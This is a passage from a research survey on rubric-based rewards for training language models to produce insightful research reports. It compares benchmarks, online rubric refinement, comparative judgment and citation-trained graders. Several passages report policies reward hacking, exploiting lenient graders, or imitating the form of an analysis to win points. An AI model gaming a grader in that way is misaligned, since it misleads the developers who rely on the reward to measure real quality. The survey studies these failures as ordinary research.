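An item can score the quality of the analysis without specifying its content. The insight dimension of DeepResearch Bench does this, so a report can earn credit for an idea that nobody expected. But it is hard to know what the grader has rewarded. In the OPPO team's results, ratings for depth and comprehensiveness were almost perfectly correlated. *DeepResearch RewardBench* states that model graders agree with experts on these benchmarks better than experts agree with one another, but that claim is about whole scoring methods, and a grader could match experts on overall quality without recognizing insight.

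*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the presence of content from its quality. The benchmark has 50 tasks and applies the same 101 items to every report. Experts based the items on 80 existing standards for reports in 20 fields. Coverage items test whether a report contains the required components and addresses them fully, while quality items test how well it handles them. A report that lists the limitations of its sources without considering how they affect its conclusion could score well on coverage but poorly on quality.

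The grader needs expertise to see that difference, and Han and colleagues expected language models to miss subtle errors and gaps in reasoning. So they had experts write guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report should include as statements the grader can check. This gives the grader knowledge it might lack, but it also brings back a list of expected content.

The tasks require some reasoning. Experts adapted them from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions with known answers, and removed anything that would reveal the answer. A report may therefore have to reach a conclusion missing from its prompt, although the experts already knew that conclusion. Han and colleagues found that current systems write reports with sources and a plausible structure but struggle with logical completeness.

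*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist to assess coverage, with items such as "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?" To assess depth, it instead has two language models compare reports in pairs. The researchers had also tried asking a model for a single rating on a fixed scale with a description of each score, but even the best graders agreed with people less than 60% of the time on every quality tested. These graders tended to form a good overall impression and miss faults.

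Wang and colleagues report that their evaluation methods, including pairwise comparison for depth, agreed closely with human judgments. They tested 17 systems and concluded that most were better at collecting information than at producing insightful, well-reasoned reports. Their choice of methods suggests that a checklist can measure coverage well enough, but not depth. However, a pairwise comparison shows only which of two reports is deeper, and both may be shallow.

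### Requiring a reason or a decision

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of 223 professional tasks, is the most ambitious attempt to reward insight with yes-or-no items. In one task, a sales executive celebrates an $85,000 deal with a financial company of 12,000 people. The files list six contacts at the company, all users or technical staff. Nobody from procurement, legal, security or finance appears, so the company has probably not begun to approve the purchase. The files support this conclusion but do not state it, so it is close to an insight in the sense used here.

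The prompt gives no hint that anything is wrong. Maloo also removed comments that gave the answer away, such as a note calling some contract terms "Surprisingly loose", and reworded facts that stood out from the surrounding text. These precautions matter as much as the wording of the items, because if the files already contain a conclusion, a model can find it just by reading.

Items should require an explanation of why something is true. In a task about announcing layoffs, an early item required only that the response identify the remaining employees as the main audience, so a model could pass by restating the task. The revised item also requires the reason, which is that these employees determine the company's future and may leave. Items should also test for action, for example by requiring the response to propose a way to reduce a risk rather than just mention it.

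Each rubric has five mandatory items, at least one of which tests the key insight, and ten others. The score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any mandatory item fails} \\ 0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the share of five "good-to-have" items met and $\bar{i}$ the share of five "ideal" items met.

This rule would reverse the earlier result for the imaginary reports A and B on school start times. Suppose the only mandatory item requires the conclusion that the new grading scale undermines the main studies, which B reaches and A misses. If B also meets half the items in each of the other groups, it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. A scores 0 however many other items it meets, and so does report A+, which mentions the new scale but draws the old conclusion.

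The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory items on 27.9% of the tasks. It averaged 82.6% on the tasks it passed. On those it failed, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have items, so an ordinary weighted sum would have given many of these responses a respectable score. The two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, passed 82 tasks between them, but they both passed only 26 of these, so a rubric written by one model could easily leave out an insight that another would have included. Maloo had at least three models draft each rubric and then chose the best items himself.

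The low pass rate is hard to interpret because no human experts attempted the tasks. Maloo argues that models know the relevant concepts but fail to apply them unprompted. However, he did not run the same tasks with hints, so the results don't show whether the models failed to notice a problem or noticed it but failed to solve it. The only grader, Gemini 3 Flash, was also instructed to accept an item if the response addressed its substance, even imperfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies learn to exploit this kind of leniency.

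A rubric writer's mistake also does more harm when the item is mandatory. In another task, a company with six months of money left must choose between layoffs and a 40% pay cut for everyone. One mandatory item requires the response to choose layoffs, because the best employees would leave after a pay cut. That is a reasonable argument, but a response with a better argument for the pay cut would score zero. Maloo's own checklist for rubric writers warns against allowing only one right answer. An item from a salary negotiation task is more flexible. The files contain four signs that a candidate may be exaggerating a rival job offer, and the response has to identify any two.

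The scoring rule would also cause problems in training. On 110 of the 223 tasks, none of the eight models that Maloo analyzed most closely passed. If every answer to a prompt scores zero, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Even a policy with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts on 44% of prompts. Capping failed answers at a low score instead of giving them zero would restore some differences between them, but these would again be differences in coverage.

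### Specifying the analysis but not the answer

*RubricAtlas* avoids prescribing conclusions. For oil and gas producers, one question is which verifiable capabilities give the company an advantage over its competitors, and whether that advantage can last. Among other things, the items under this question require a comparison with named competitors on comparable measures. A report that compares the company only with an industry average earns no credit for that part. But the items do not specify what the advantage is, so a report can earn full credit with an advantage that no analyst had noticed.

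The rubric also gives a weight of 20 to questions that only a minority of expert reports address, compared with 10 for questions that most address. A research type has on average about five common questions and four minority ones. A report that fully answered all the common questions and none of the others would score about 38%, compared with 56% if the weights were equal.

All ten AI agents did worse on the minority questions. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, scored 67.1 on the common questions and 54.2 on the minority ones. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead on the common questions alone, so the minority questions helped to distinguish the agents. Doubling their weight did not change which agent came first, because Claude Opus 5.5 would also have led with equal weights.

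An uncommon analysis is not necessarily insightful. The typical minority question appears in eight expert reports from six institutions, and the researchers usually dropped any question that fewer than three reports addressed, so a question that only one brilliant analyst thought to ask would probably be left out. However, the weights do not reward rarity alone, because the researchers also checked the minority questions for analytical depth.

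Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) give similar advice to the language model that writes their rubrics in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They tell it that a rubric "must not be merely a checklist" of what an answer mentions. They discourage items that only check for mentions, without banning them, and recommend testing how the parts of an answer work together. If a user asks for advice, for example, an item might check whether the preceding analysis supports the recommendation. A similar item could catch report A+, whose remark about the grading scale has no effect on its conclusion.

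Weng and colleagues trained four models with these rubrics, an overall rating and, where possible, automatic checks of requirements such as length. All four improved on tests of writing and instruction-following. Three non-expert annotators compared answers from one of the models before and after training, and a majority preferred the trained version for 51% of prompts and the original for 9%. The researchers did not measure insight, and they did not compare rubrics written with and without the advice against checklists, so the effect of that advice is unknown.

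### The dilemma of specific and general items

A specific rubric item rewards a report for matching what the item's writer already knew, while a general item can reward something new. But with a general item, the grader still has to decide whether the report shows insight, which is the question the item was meant to settle. The three items below, invented for the report on school start times, show this trade-off.

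| Item | What can earn credit | What the grader must decide |
|---|---|---|
| States that better attendance may explain the rise in grades | One explanation | Whether the report states it |
| Tests an explanation other than sleep against the studies' data | Any explanation the data can test | Whether the report makes a genuine test |
| Offers a valuable insight about the rise in grades | Any good idea | What counts as a valuable insight |

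*RubricAtlas* measured something close to this trade-off. Two language models graded the same AI reports using the detailed items and ten general rules for finding flawed arguments. Their verdicts on the detailed items agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. On the general rules, the median kappa was 0.16 and the highest was 0.29, for a rule about calculations. For a rule on whether reports kept the qualifications in their sources, one grader found violations in 341 reports and the other in 25, with only 8 in common.

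The comparison is not perfectly fair to general rules, because the two graders differed more in how much reasoning they used for those rules than for the detailed items, and because finding a rare fault is a different task from confirming that something is present. But the gap is large, and it appears even though the detailed items do not state the conclusion a report should reach. Specifying the kind of analysis therefore seems to preserve much of a checklist's reliability. It does not settle whether the analysis is right, which is what the graders disagreed about.

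Model graders do especially poorly on novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, took research questions from 50 examples of published computer-science work and paired each with a question that GPT-5.5 had proposed from the same background papers. Two experts, who did not know which was which, rated the published question less obvious in 78% and 56% of pairs. Two model graders rated GPT-5.5's question less obvious in 82% and 52%. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs and with the models on 22% to 40%. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found that graders were also inconsistent. Telling a grader that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Related papers and extra reasoning helped little.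 An expert preferred the human idea to the AI idea in all 30 pairs checked, but the researchers had chosen 25 of those pairs because the strongest grader had got them wrong, so the result confirms those errors but does not show that graders are always wrong.

### Designs that soften the dilemma

A rubric might replace a broad question about novelty with a narrower one. The experts in the study of research questions complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were small variations on a background paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the model graders which question in each pair was tied more closely to a single paper, dataset or measure. When the less closely tied question counted as the winner, the graders matched the first expert's choice in 72% to 76% of pairs and the second expert's in 46% to 50%. In a second test, with new AI questions written to be broader, the graders matched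 each expert's choice in 42% to 50% of pairs.

The evidence is weak for the strong connection the researchers see between narrowness and what the experts consider obvious. Always choosing the published question would have matched the two experts in 78% and 56% of the original pairs, and in 62% and 56% of the new ones. In both tests, the graders' answers about narrowness matched each expert less often than that rule would have. The graders may have agreed with the experts mainly because both groups usually favored the published question. A narrower item is easier to apply, but developers still have to show that it measures the quality they care about.

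Combining rubric items with an overall rating has better support. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether a grader can pick out the best answers, Weng and colleagues' rubrics scored 77.0 alone, an overall rating scored 80.0, and the two together scored 84.7. In training, one model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall rating alone, to 57.9 with the rubrics alone, and to 58.4 with both. An overall rating at least lets an unexpected idea affect the reward. These tests did not isolate insight, so the gain may have come from other qualities that the rubrics missed.

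The most promising items for research reports specify an analysis and leave its result open, like the second item in the table above. They can credit the attendance explanation, the new grading scale or something the rubric writer never considered. Developers can also use the same kind of item for many topics, so a policy cannot earn the points by memorizing one conclusion. If such an item were mandatory, a report could not make up for a missing analysis with more facts. Requiring the analysis would be safer than requiring a particular conclusion, because a report could disagree with the rubric writer and still pass.

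A policy could still learn to imitate the analysis, just as it could learn to add a stock list of flaws. *RubricAtlas* found that adding irrelevant or repeated text did not noticeably raise scores, but it did not test on-topic passages that lack substance, which a policy would be more likely to learn to write. The grader would have to check such passages against the studies to catch them. Even then, the item would reward only insights that come from the kind of analysis it describes.

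## Does it help to derive rubrics from comparisons or revise them during training?

A rubric written before any answers exist can't include a strength that its writer didn't foresee. Someone comparing two finished reports can see what makes one better and add that as an item. Several groups have automated this by having a language model compare answers and turn the differences into rubric items. Some do this once, before training, and others repeat it throughout training. The comparisons are used only to produce the items, and the reward is still a rubric score.

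### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric's mistakes do the most harm when they concern the best answers. They measure an answer's true quality as its percentile, from 0 to 1, among the answers the policy currently writes. In their simplified model, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its rubric score and a smaller $\beta$ means harder training. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the policy's average true quality is

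$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,w(s)\,ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of answers with a rubric score of $s$, and $w(s)$ is the weight that training gives them. This weight grows quickly with the score. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the top-scoring tenth of the original answers supplies 40% of what the policy writes after training, and the bottom tenth supplies 0.4%.

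Suppose a rubric ranks the worst 60% of answers correctly but puts the best 40% in reverse order. Light training still helps because it moves the policy away from the worst answers, but heavy training makes the policy converge on answers at the 60th percentile, which the rubric scores highest.

The proof assumes that the rubric only reorders the answers, so equally good answers get equal scores and unequal ones never tie. Real rubrics often break this assumption. For example, two reports tie when they differ only in an insight that no item covers. The "best" answers are also only the best that the policy already writes. The theorem shows where a rubric most needs to be accurate, but it doesn't show that comparing answers will make the rubric accurate there.

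Zhang and colleagues tested that part. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers used it to score answers from stronger models, then gave GPT-4.1 the top two and asked for a rubric that separated them better. In the fullest version, they did this four times with a pool of 16 answers from several leading models. They then kept the rubric unchanged while using it to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

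| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | Correct on pairs of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Four strong pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Four strong pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |

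The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. But the score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. Refining the rubrics also delayed reward hacking. On medical prompts, the win rate began to collapse after about 60 training steps with the original rubric and about 160 with the most refined one.

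The last column shows that even the best rubrics ranked only about half the pairs of good answers correctly, although Zhang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes.

### Adding items while the model trains

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds rubric items at every training step. The current policy and an earlier version answer the same prompt. The language model o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and gives each one a weight. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight new items to the human-written ones, and all of them count towards the reward for that step. The instructions forbid o3-mini to add items from its own knowledge, so every new item has to come from one of the answers.

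AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a reference system. Adding items raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on this test from 46.4% to 55.0%. The win rate was 48.1% when o3-mini saw one answer at a time instead of a pair, so comparing answers seems to help. However, on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the improvement.

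Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing items. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of items, so it excludes cases where the value of one part depends on another. It also doesn't cover cases where a new item is wrong.

One of their examples shows that this can matter. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards the answer that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues say the rubric overlooks a desirable addition, the remark that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so an item rewarding that remark would train the policy to make a false claim.

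DR Tulu, the deep-research model of Shao and colleagues, uses a similar loop with web searches:

1. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes initial items, which stay in the rubric permanently.
2. At each step, the policy searches and writes several reports on the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the material they drew on and the current rubric, then proposes new items. Positive items describe strengths or newly found knowledge, and negative ones describe faults such as copying sources word for word.
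4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports on all the items, and the policy is updated.
5. The program deletes any added item on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps a limited number of the rest, giving priority to those with the most varied scores.

Revising the rubric accounts for only a small part of DR Tulu's improvement. In a comparison on three benchmarks, training with only the initial items gave an average score at most 2 points lower than training with revised rubrics, although the gap was still widening. Using search results to write the initial items also helped. In a separate 500-step test, training with rubrics based on search results gave an average of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written without searching and 54.7 before this training.

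### The life of one insight

The remark about attendance in the imaginary report on school start times can illustrate such a loop. Suppose the policy writes eight reports that each earn 12 of the rubric's 20 points. All eight get a reward of 0.60, so GRPO favors none of them. One report also makes the remark about attendance. The comparing model detects this difference and adds the item "States that better attendance may explain the rise in grades," worth 4 points. The table shows what happens to the item as the same prompt comes up again, assuming nothing else changes.

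| Reports with the remark | Reward with it | Reward without it | Group average | Push towards the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.15 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.67 | – | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first row, the loop rewards a report for an idea that nobody had listed, before the policy's next update, which a fixed rubric can't do. By the second row, the item is an ordinary coverage-style item, and the policy earns the points by repeating a known conclusion. By the third, every report contains the remark, so the item has no effect and DR Tulu's program would delete it.

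The deletion rule may also remove the item too early. When one report in eight meets an item, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for an item that half the reports meet. If the rubric is full, the program drops an item for a rare insight before one for a more common feature, possibly after a single update.

The idea also has to appear in at least one of the reports being compared. If the policy includes it in 2% of its reports, a group of eight has only a 15% chance of containing it. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers from stronger models, but their policy then gets credit for matching another model's idea.

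The comparing model must also recognize the remark as valuable rather than a digression. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that model graders often disagreed with experts about which research question was less obvious, and a comparing model may have the same weakness. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which refines rubrics with artificial pairs of answers, acknowledges that its comparing model may misjudge answers whose quality it cannot verify. If the remark about attendance is false but persuasive, the loop can spread it as efficiently as a true one.

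DR Tulu's results suggest that most of the benefit comes from simpler differences. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the small model they had started from, 1,000 training steps still raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 using the GPT models. The gain would probably have shrunk more if the method depended on spotting subtle ideas.

Training is most likely to improve insight if the policy learns a general way of reasoning rather than individual conclusions. If new items on thousands of prompts reward conclusions that only one report reached, training might strengthen whatever reasoning produced them. None of these studies tested this separately from the other effects of training.

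### Replacing items that every answer meets

A developer can replace an item that every answer meets with a harder one instead of deleting it. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RARE* while training a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested, so the replacement item tested whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

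The same approach could improve the item about attendance. Once every report contains the remark, the next item might penalize reports that do not check it against the studies' data. That item would reward more than repeating the remark, but the comparing model would have to generate it.

On a 100-point scale, scripts scored 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics, 74.0 with new items that described desired qualities and 75.8 with new items that described flaws. Human raters preferred the flaw-based version in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13. An adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored 70.4, slightly below the fixed rubrics, but it had no searches to draw on, so this is not a full test of the original method.

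Some of the new items also stopped separating the scripts. Tian and colleagues tracked items that had done so when first introduced. When the same prompts came up again, 34% of the items about desired qualities and 25% of those about flaws were fully met by all eight new scripts.

*MetaRubric* (2026) provides evidence that the order of the revisions matters more than the final rubric. Its full method raised a model's score on the hard version of HealthBench from 8.8 to 13.0. Retraining from the start with only the final rubric gave a score of 9.0. The revisions may therefore have helped mainly by targeting the model's current weaknesses, and less by describing a good answer better.

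### What the new items check

Comparisons do not necessarily lead to fewer coverage-style items. Shao and colleagues measured the share of items that state specific content, such as "The response should mention benchmarks A and B", instead of just requiring a discussion of benchmarks. It was 22% for rubrics written without searching, 56% for the initial search-based items and 52% for those added during training. They consider specificity an advantage, because a model can satisfy a vague item with a superficial mention. But these are also the items that reward a policy for repeating a known conclusion.

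Some methods build in this preference. *QUBRIC* (2026) has a model write rubric items by comparing a better answer with a worse one, but tells it not to write "abstract rubrics requiring the grader's own knowledge." *EvoLM* (2026) trains its rubric writer by rewarding items that widen the score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Items with specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3% of the total, while items that were only a short label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The paper describes this as a move towards "pattern matching over concrete criteria", which small graders do more reliably.

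The items Rezaei and colleagues collected are often more general. Their ten most common themes include practicality, causal reasoning (6.2%) and combining evidence (4.9%). One item for a question about nerve cells requires the answer to "balance depth with relevance". As with other general items, the grader has to decide what counts as depth.

In the medical rubrics of Zhang and colleagues, the most common change was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of changes), while 3.3% required causal explanations. In their main example, an item distinguishes two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms by checking which one mentions urgent imaging. The sentence recommending imaging could be the most important in the answer, so it deserves an item, but that item still checks coverage.

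Comparisons are particularly good at revealing unexpected faults. Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, with one initial rubric item about citing the first paper in the field. Some of the answers contained irrelevant Python code. The revised rubric penalized this code, which then became less common. A model comparing answers can recognize stray code much more easily than an original argument.

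### Learning from experts' choices

The comparing model can rely on people to judge which answer is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three people judging each pair. The researchers then trained a model to write rubrics, rewarding it mainly when its rubric gave the preferred report a higher score.

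On new pairs, these rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general human-written rubric. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, so there was limited room for improvement.

This method transfers some of the experts' taste to new questions, but it does not solve the problem of unforeseen insights. The rubric writer is given the question but not the reports to be scored, so it can learn that experts like a certain kind of analysis but can't respond to a good idea in a particular report. The experts were also told to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request, so insight could influence their choices only through those qualities or their overall impression.

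### Did anyone measure insight?

The same study trained one deep-research agent with different rubrics and tested it on DeepResearch Bench, whose "depth" score covers insight. Depth was 38.5 before training, 39.7 after training with GPT-5's rubrics and 48.1 with the learned ones. Comprehensiveness went from 38.9 to 41.1 and 48.3, so the learned rubrics raised both scores by about the same amount. The rise in depth is the best evidence so far that rubrics derived from comparisons can improve something besides coverage, but it is weak because a language model assigns both scores, and the two were almost perfectly correlated in the OPPO team's results.

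Shao and colleagues tested synthesis with 47 expert-written questions about genetic diseases. A report passed if it stated how several sources relate, so it could pass without reaching a new conclusion. DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems, but the test did not compare fixed rubrics with revised ones.

*CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark, treats reasoning and synthesis as the two parts of insight and assesses them by comparing reports. Such a benchmark could test revised rubrics more directly, especially if specialists made the comparisons. The questions would have to be new to the policy, because it may answer its training questions by repeating insights that the rubric has already rewarded.

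## Can originality be rewarded without a list of items?

Developers can also try to reward originality without listing what a good report should contain. They can ask for an overall verdict on the text, wait to see what a field cites or publishes next, learn particular researchers' tastes, or run the proposed experiments. Any of these could favor an idea nobody had thought to list, but each brings in the preferences of whoever supplies the verdict.

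### Verdicts on the whole text

Psychologists have long measured creativity this way. Amabile (1982), in *Social Psychology of Creativity*, treated a work as creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. In her consensual assessment technique, people who know the field rate a set of poems, stories or collages. They get no definition of creativity and rate the works against one another instead of against an ideal. Panels usually reach a reliability of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 would mean that a second panel of the same kind agreed perfectly with the first.

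These figures describe a panel's average rating, and single judges agree much less. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A panel of ten can therefore reach a reliability of 0.8 even if its members' ratings correlate with one another at only 0.29. Adding cheaper, nonexpert judges doesn't solve the problem either. When Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 10 experts and 106 nonexperts rate the same 205 poems, the nonexperts' ratings did not match the experts'.

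Comparative judgment makes each decision easier. A judge sees two works and says which is better, and a statistical model finds the quality scores $q$ that best explain all the results:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

Comparative judgement ranks works from pairwise comparisons, much as chess ratings rank players from games. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert and colleagues, 2019) found that, across 49 assessments, a reliability of 0.7 took 10 to 14 comparisons per work, and 0.9 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two reports, so 16 reports on one prompt would need 80 to 112 comparisons even for 0.7, far more than people could supply for every prompt in a training run.

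Experts also seem to find research proposals hard to judge. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement rose to 68%, counting only strongly confident preferences. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix, and some came from disputes about whether a technique would work.

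Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and they estimate agreement on these at 77%. Like the filters that developers apply to rubric items, this one improves reliability by discarding close calls. It is likely to drop proposals that half the experts admire and half dismiss, which may include some of the most original ones.

### Language models as judges

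People cannot make enough comparisons, so a language model usually has to make them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* tested models on 331 groups of two to four research reports, without giving them a rubric. The models were right more often when they read the reports in a group together than when they scored each one separately, by about 25 percentage points for pairs, 26 for groups of three and 28 for groups of four. DeepSeek-V3, for example, picked the better report in 80.0% of pairs by comparing and 50.6% by scoring. Separate scores tended to cluster at 80 and 85 out of 100, so many reports tied.

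This is good evidence for comparing reports instead of giving each a bare rating. It does not show that comparison is a better way to identify insight than a rubric, because the benchmark's correct answers come from rubric scores. Annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them checked the rankings, but they also based their decisions on the rubrics. They agreed on 63% of rankings at first and about 85% after discussion. If a model ranked a report higher for an insight the rubric missed, the benchmark would usually count that as a mistake.

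Many of the recorded mistakes may be partly of this kind. In a manual check of 52 wrong verdicts, 63.5% relied on criteria outside the rubric. One question asked how reinforcement learning compares with distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The report that explained this scored 55.6, and the other scored 33.3. All three graders preferred the lower-scoring report, which had more recent sources and described experiments. Their verdicts count as three errors, though a reader might reasonably agree with them.

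Other mistakes are harder to defend. Gemini-2.5-Flash praised a report with no references for being specific, while acknowledging that the studies the report mentioned might not be real. Reordering the reports also changed models' accuracy by up to 7 points.

Models are worse than experts at judging research proposals. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and most models did little better than guessing. A developer could train a model to do better on such pairs, but one of the people behind *TASTE* thinks it's unclear how far progress on one hard-to-verify research benchmark carries over to others.

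### What a field goes on to cite

Citations provide millions of judgments about papers without the need to recruit judges. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subject area and period, where one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained language models to predict the more cited paper from both titles and abstracts. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the papers swapped places. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

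The trained grader then supplied the reward for a second model, which proposed follow-up ideas to recent papers. For each paper, the policy writes $G$ ideas and the grader compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise.

In such a tournament among the imaginary reports on school start times, a perceptive grader would prefer report B to both others. B covers the least but concludes that the new grading scale undermines the main studies, while A+ only mentions the scale and A misses it. The grader might also prefer A+ to A, which would make the rewards 1 for B, 0.5 for A+ and 0 for A. GRPO would then push the policy towards B, even if nobody had written an item about grading scales. A grader that values completeness might instead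 put A+ first and B last, in which case GRPO would push the policy away from B.

A tournament does not reward variety either. If fifteen of sixteen ideas are nearly the same and the grader favors them, each of the fifteen beats the unusual one. Although the grader can tell that the ideas differ, it only picks the better one.

A panel of three language models judged the trained 30-billion-parameter policy better than its untrained version on 81.5% of papers. But a policy trained with a grader that was not trained on citations won on 73.0%, so citations account for only part of the improvement. They mattered more for papers published after the training period, where the win rates were 83.0% with the citation-trained grader and 70.5% with the other. The evaluation relied mainly on language models, and nobody carried out the ideas.

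Citations also reflect popularity. To reduce the effect of famous names and fashionable subjects, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic and, in another test, papers on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the grader had learned more than which names and subjects were popular. However, the citation-trained grader also became better at predicting which papers would get more attention online, improving from 78.1% to 86.3%. The attention score counts mentions in places such as social media and the news, and does not measure scientific quality.

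The delay before original work gets cited may be a more serious problem. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. The newest papers in Tong and colleagues' tests had been out for less than two years. A grader trained on citation counts taken so soon after publication could learn to prefer ideas that catch on quickly.

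### Anticipating the next paper

A later paper can also provide an example of insight. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He proposed that fish oil might treat the syndrome, a conclusion neither group of papers had stated.

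*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of reasoning into a training task. For each later paper, a language model picked out two earlier papers whose ideas that paper had combined, and summarized the insight the combination made possible. The model being trained, which has 4 billion parameters, reads summaries of the two earlier papers and has to propose that insight. A grader rates the proposal's similarity to the actual insight from 1 to 10, and this rating is the reward.

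Training raised the model's average score on later papers from 4.75 to 5.97, compared with 4.43 for the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. A 5 or 6 on the grading scale means partial overlap that misses at least one central mechanism, so the model's answers were usually incomplete. The model trained only on papers about language processing but improved in all 15 other areas tested, from robotics to economics. This suggests it learned something general about combining papers, as a developer would hope when rewarding insight.

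To check the results, two PhD students rated how closely the proposals in 30 pairs matched the real insights. The trained model's proposal was closer in 89.7% of the pairs that were not tied. On another 15 pairs, they found the trained model's ideas clearer and about as complex to implement. They were not asked whether any of the ideas was original or likely to be true.

The reward discourages some kinds of originality. It scores similarity to one known insight, so it is in effect a single coverage-style item with partial credit, although the answer comes from a paper the policy has not seen. A better idea from the same two parent papers would score badly. Under the grading instructions, a statement that proposes "a new framework/direction" loses points. This rule makes sense for measuring similarity, but it makes the reward a poor guide to novelty.

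Another possible problem is that every insight in the training set combines two papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that language models already propose connections far more often than people do. Training on thousands more could strengthen this tendency, even if each connection becomes more precise.

### The taste of one researcher

A field's collective judgment averages out the differences between its members. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on many scientists' ratings, while Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained a separate one for each researcher. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated ideas from −2 to 2, and three language models scored the same ideas. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as a PhD researcher did.

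| Whose order? | Model trained on own ratings | Model trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings | Models trained on language models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

The two people's tastes differed, but they were much closer to each other than to any language model's. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the reward models trained on language models' scores also received a literature review as input. Still, a developer who substitutes a language model's preferences for a researcher's could easily train for the wrong taste.

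Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Its reward is

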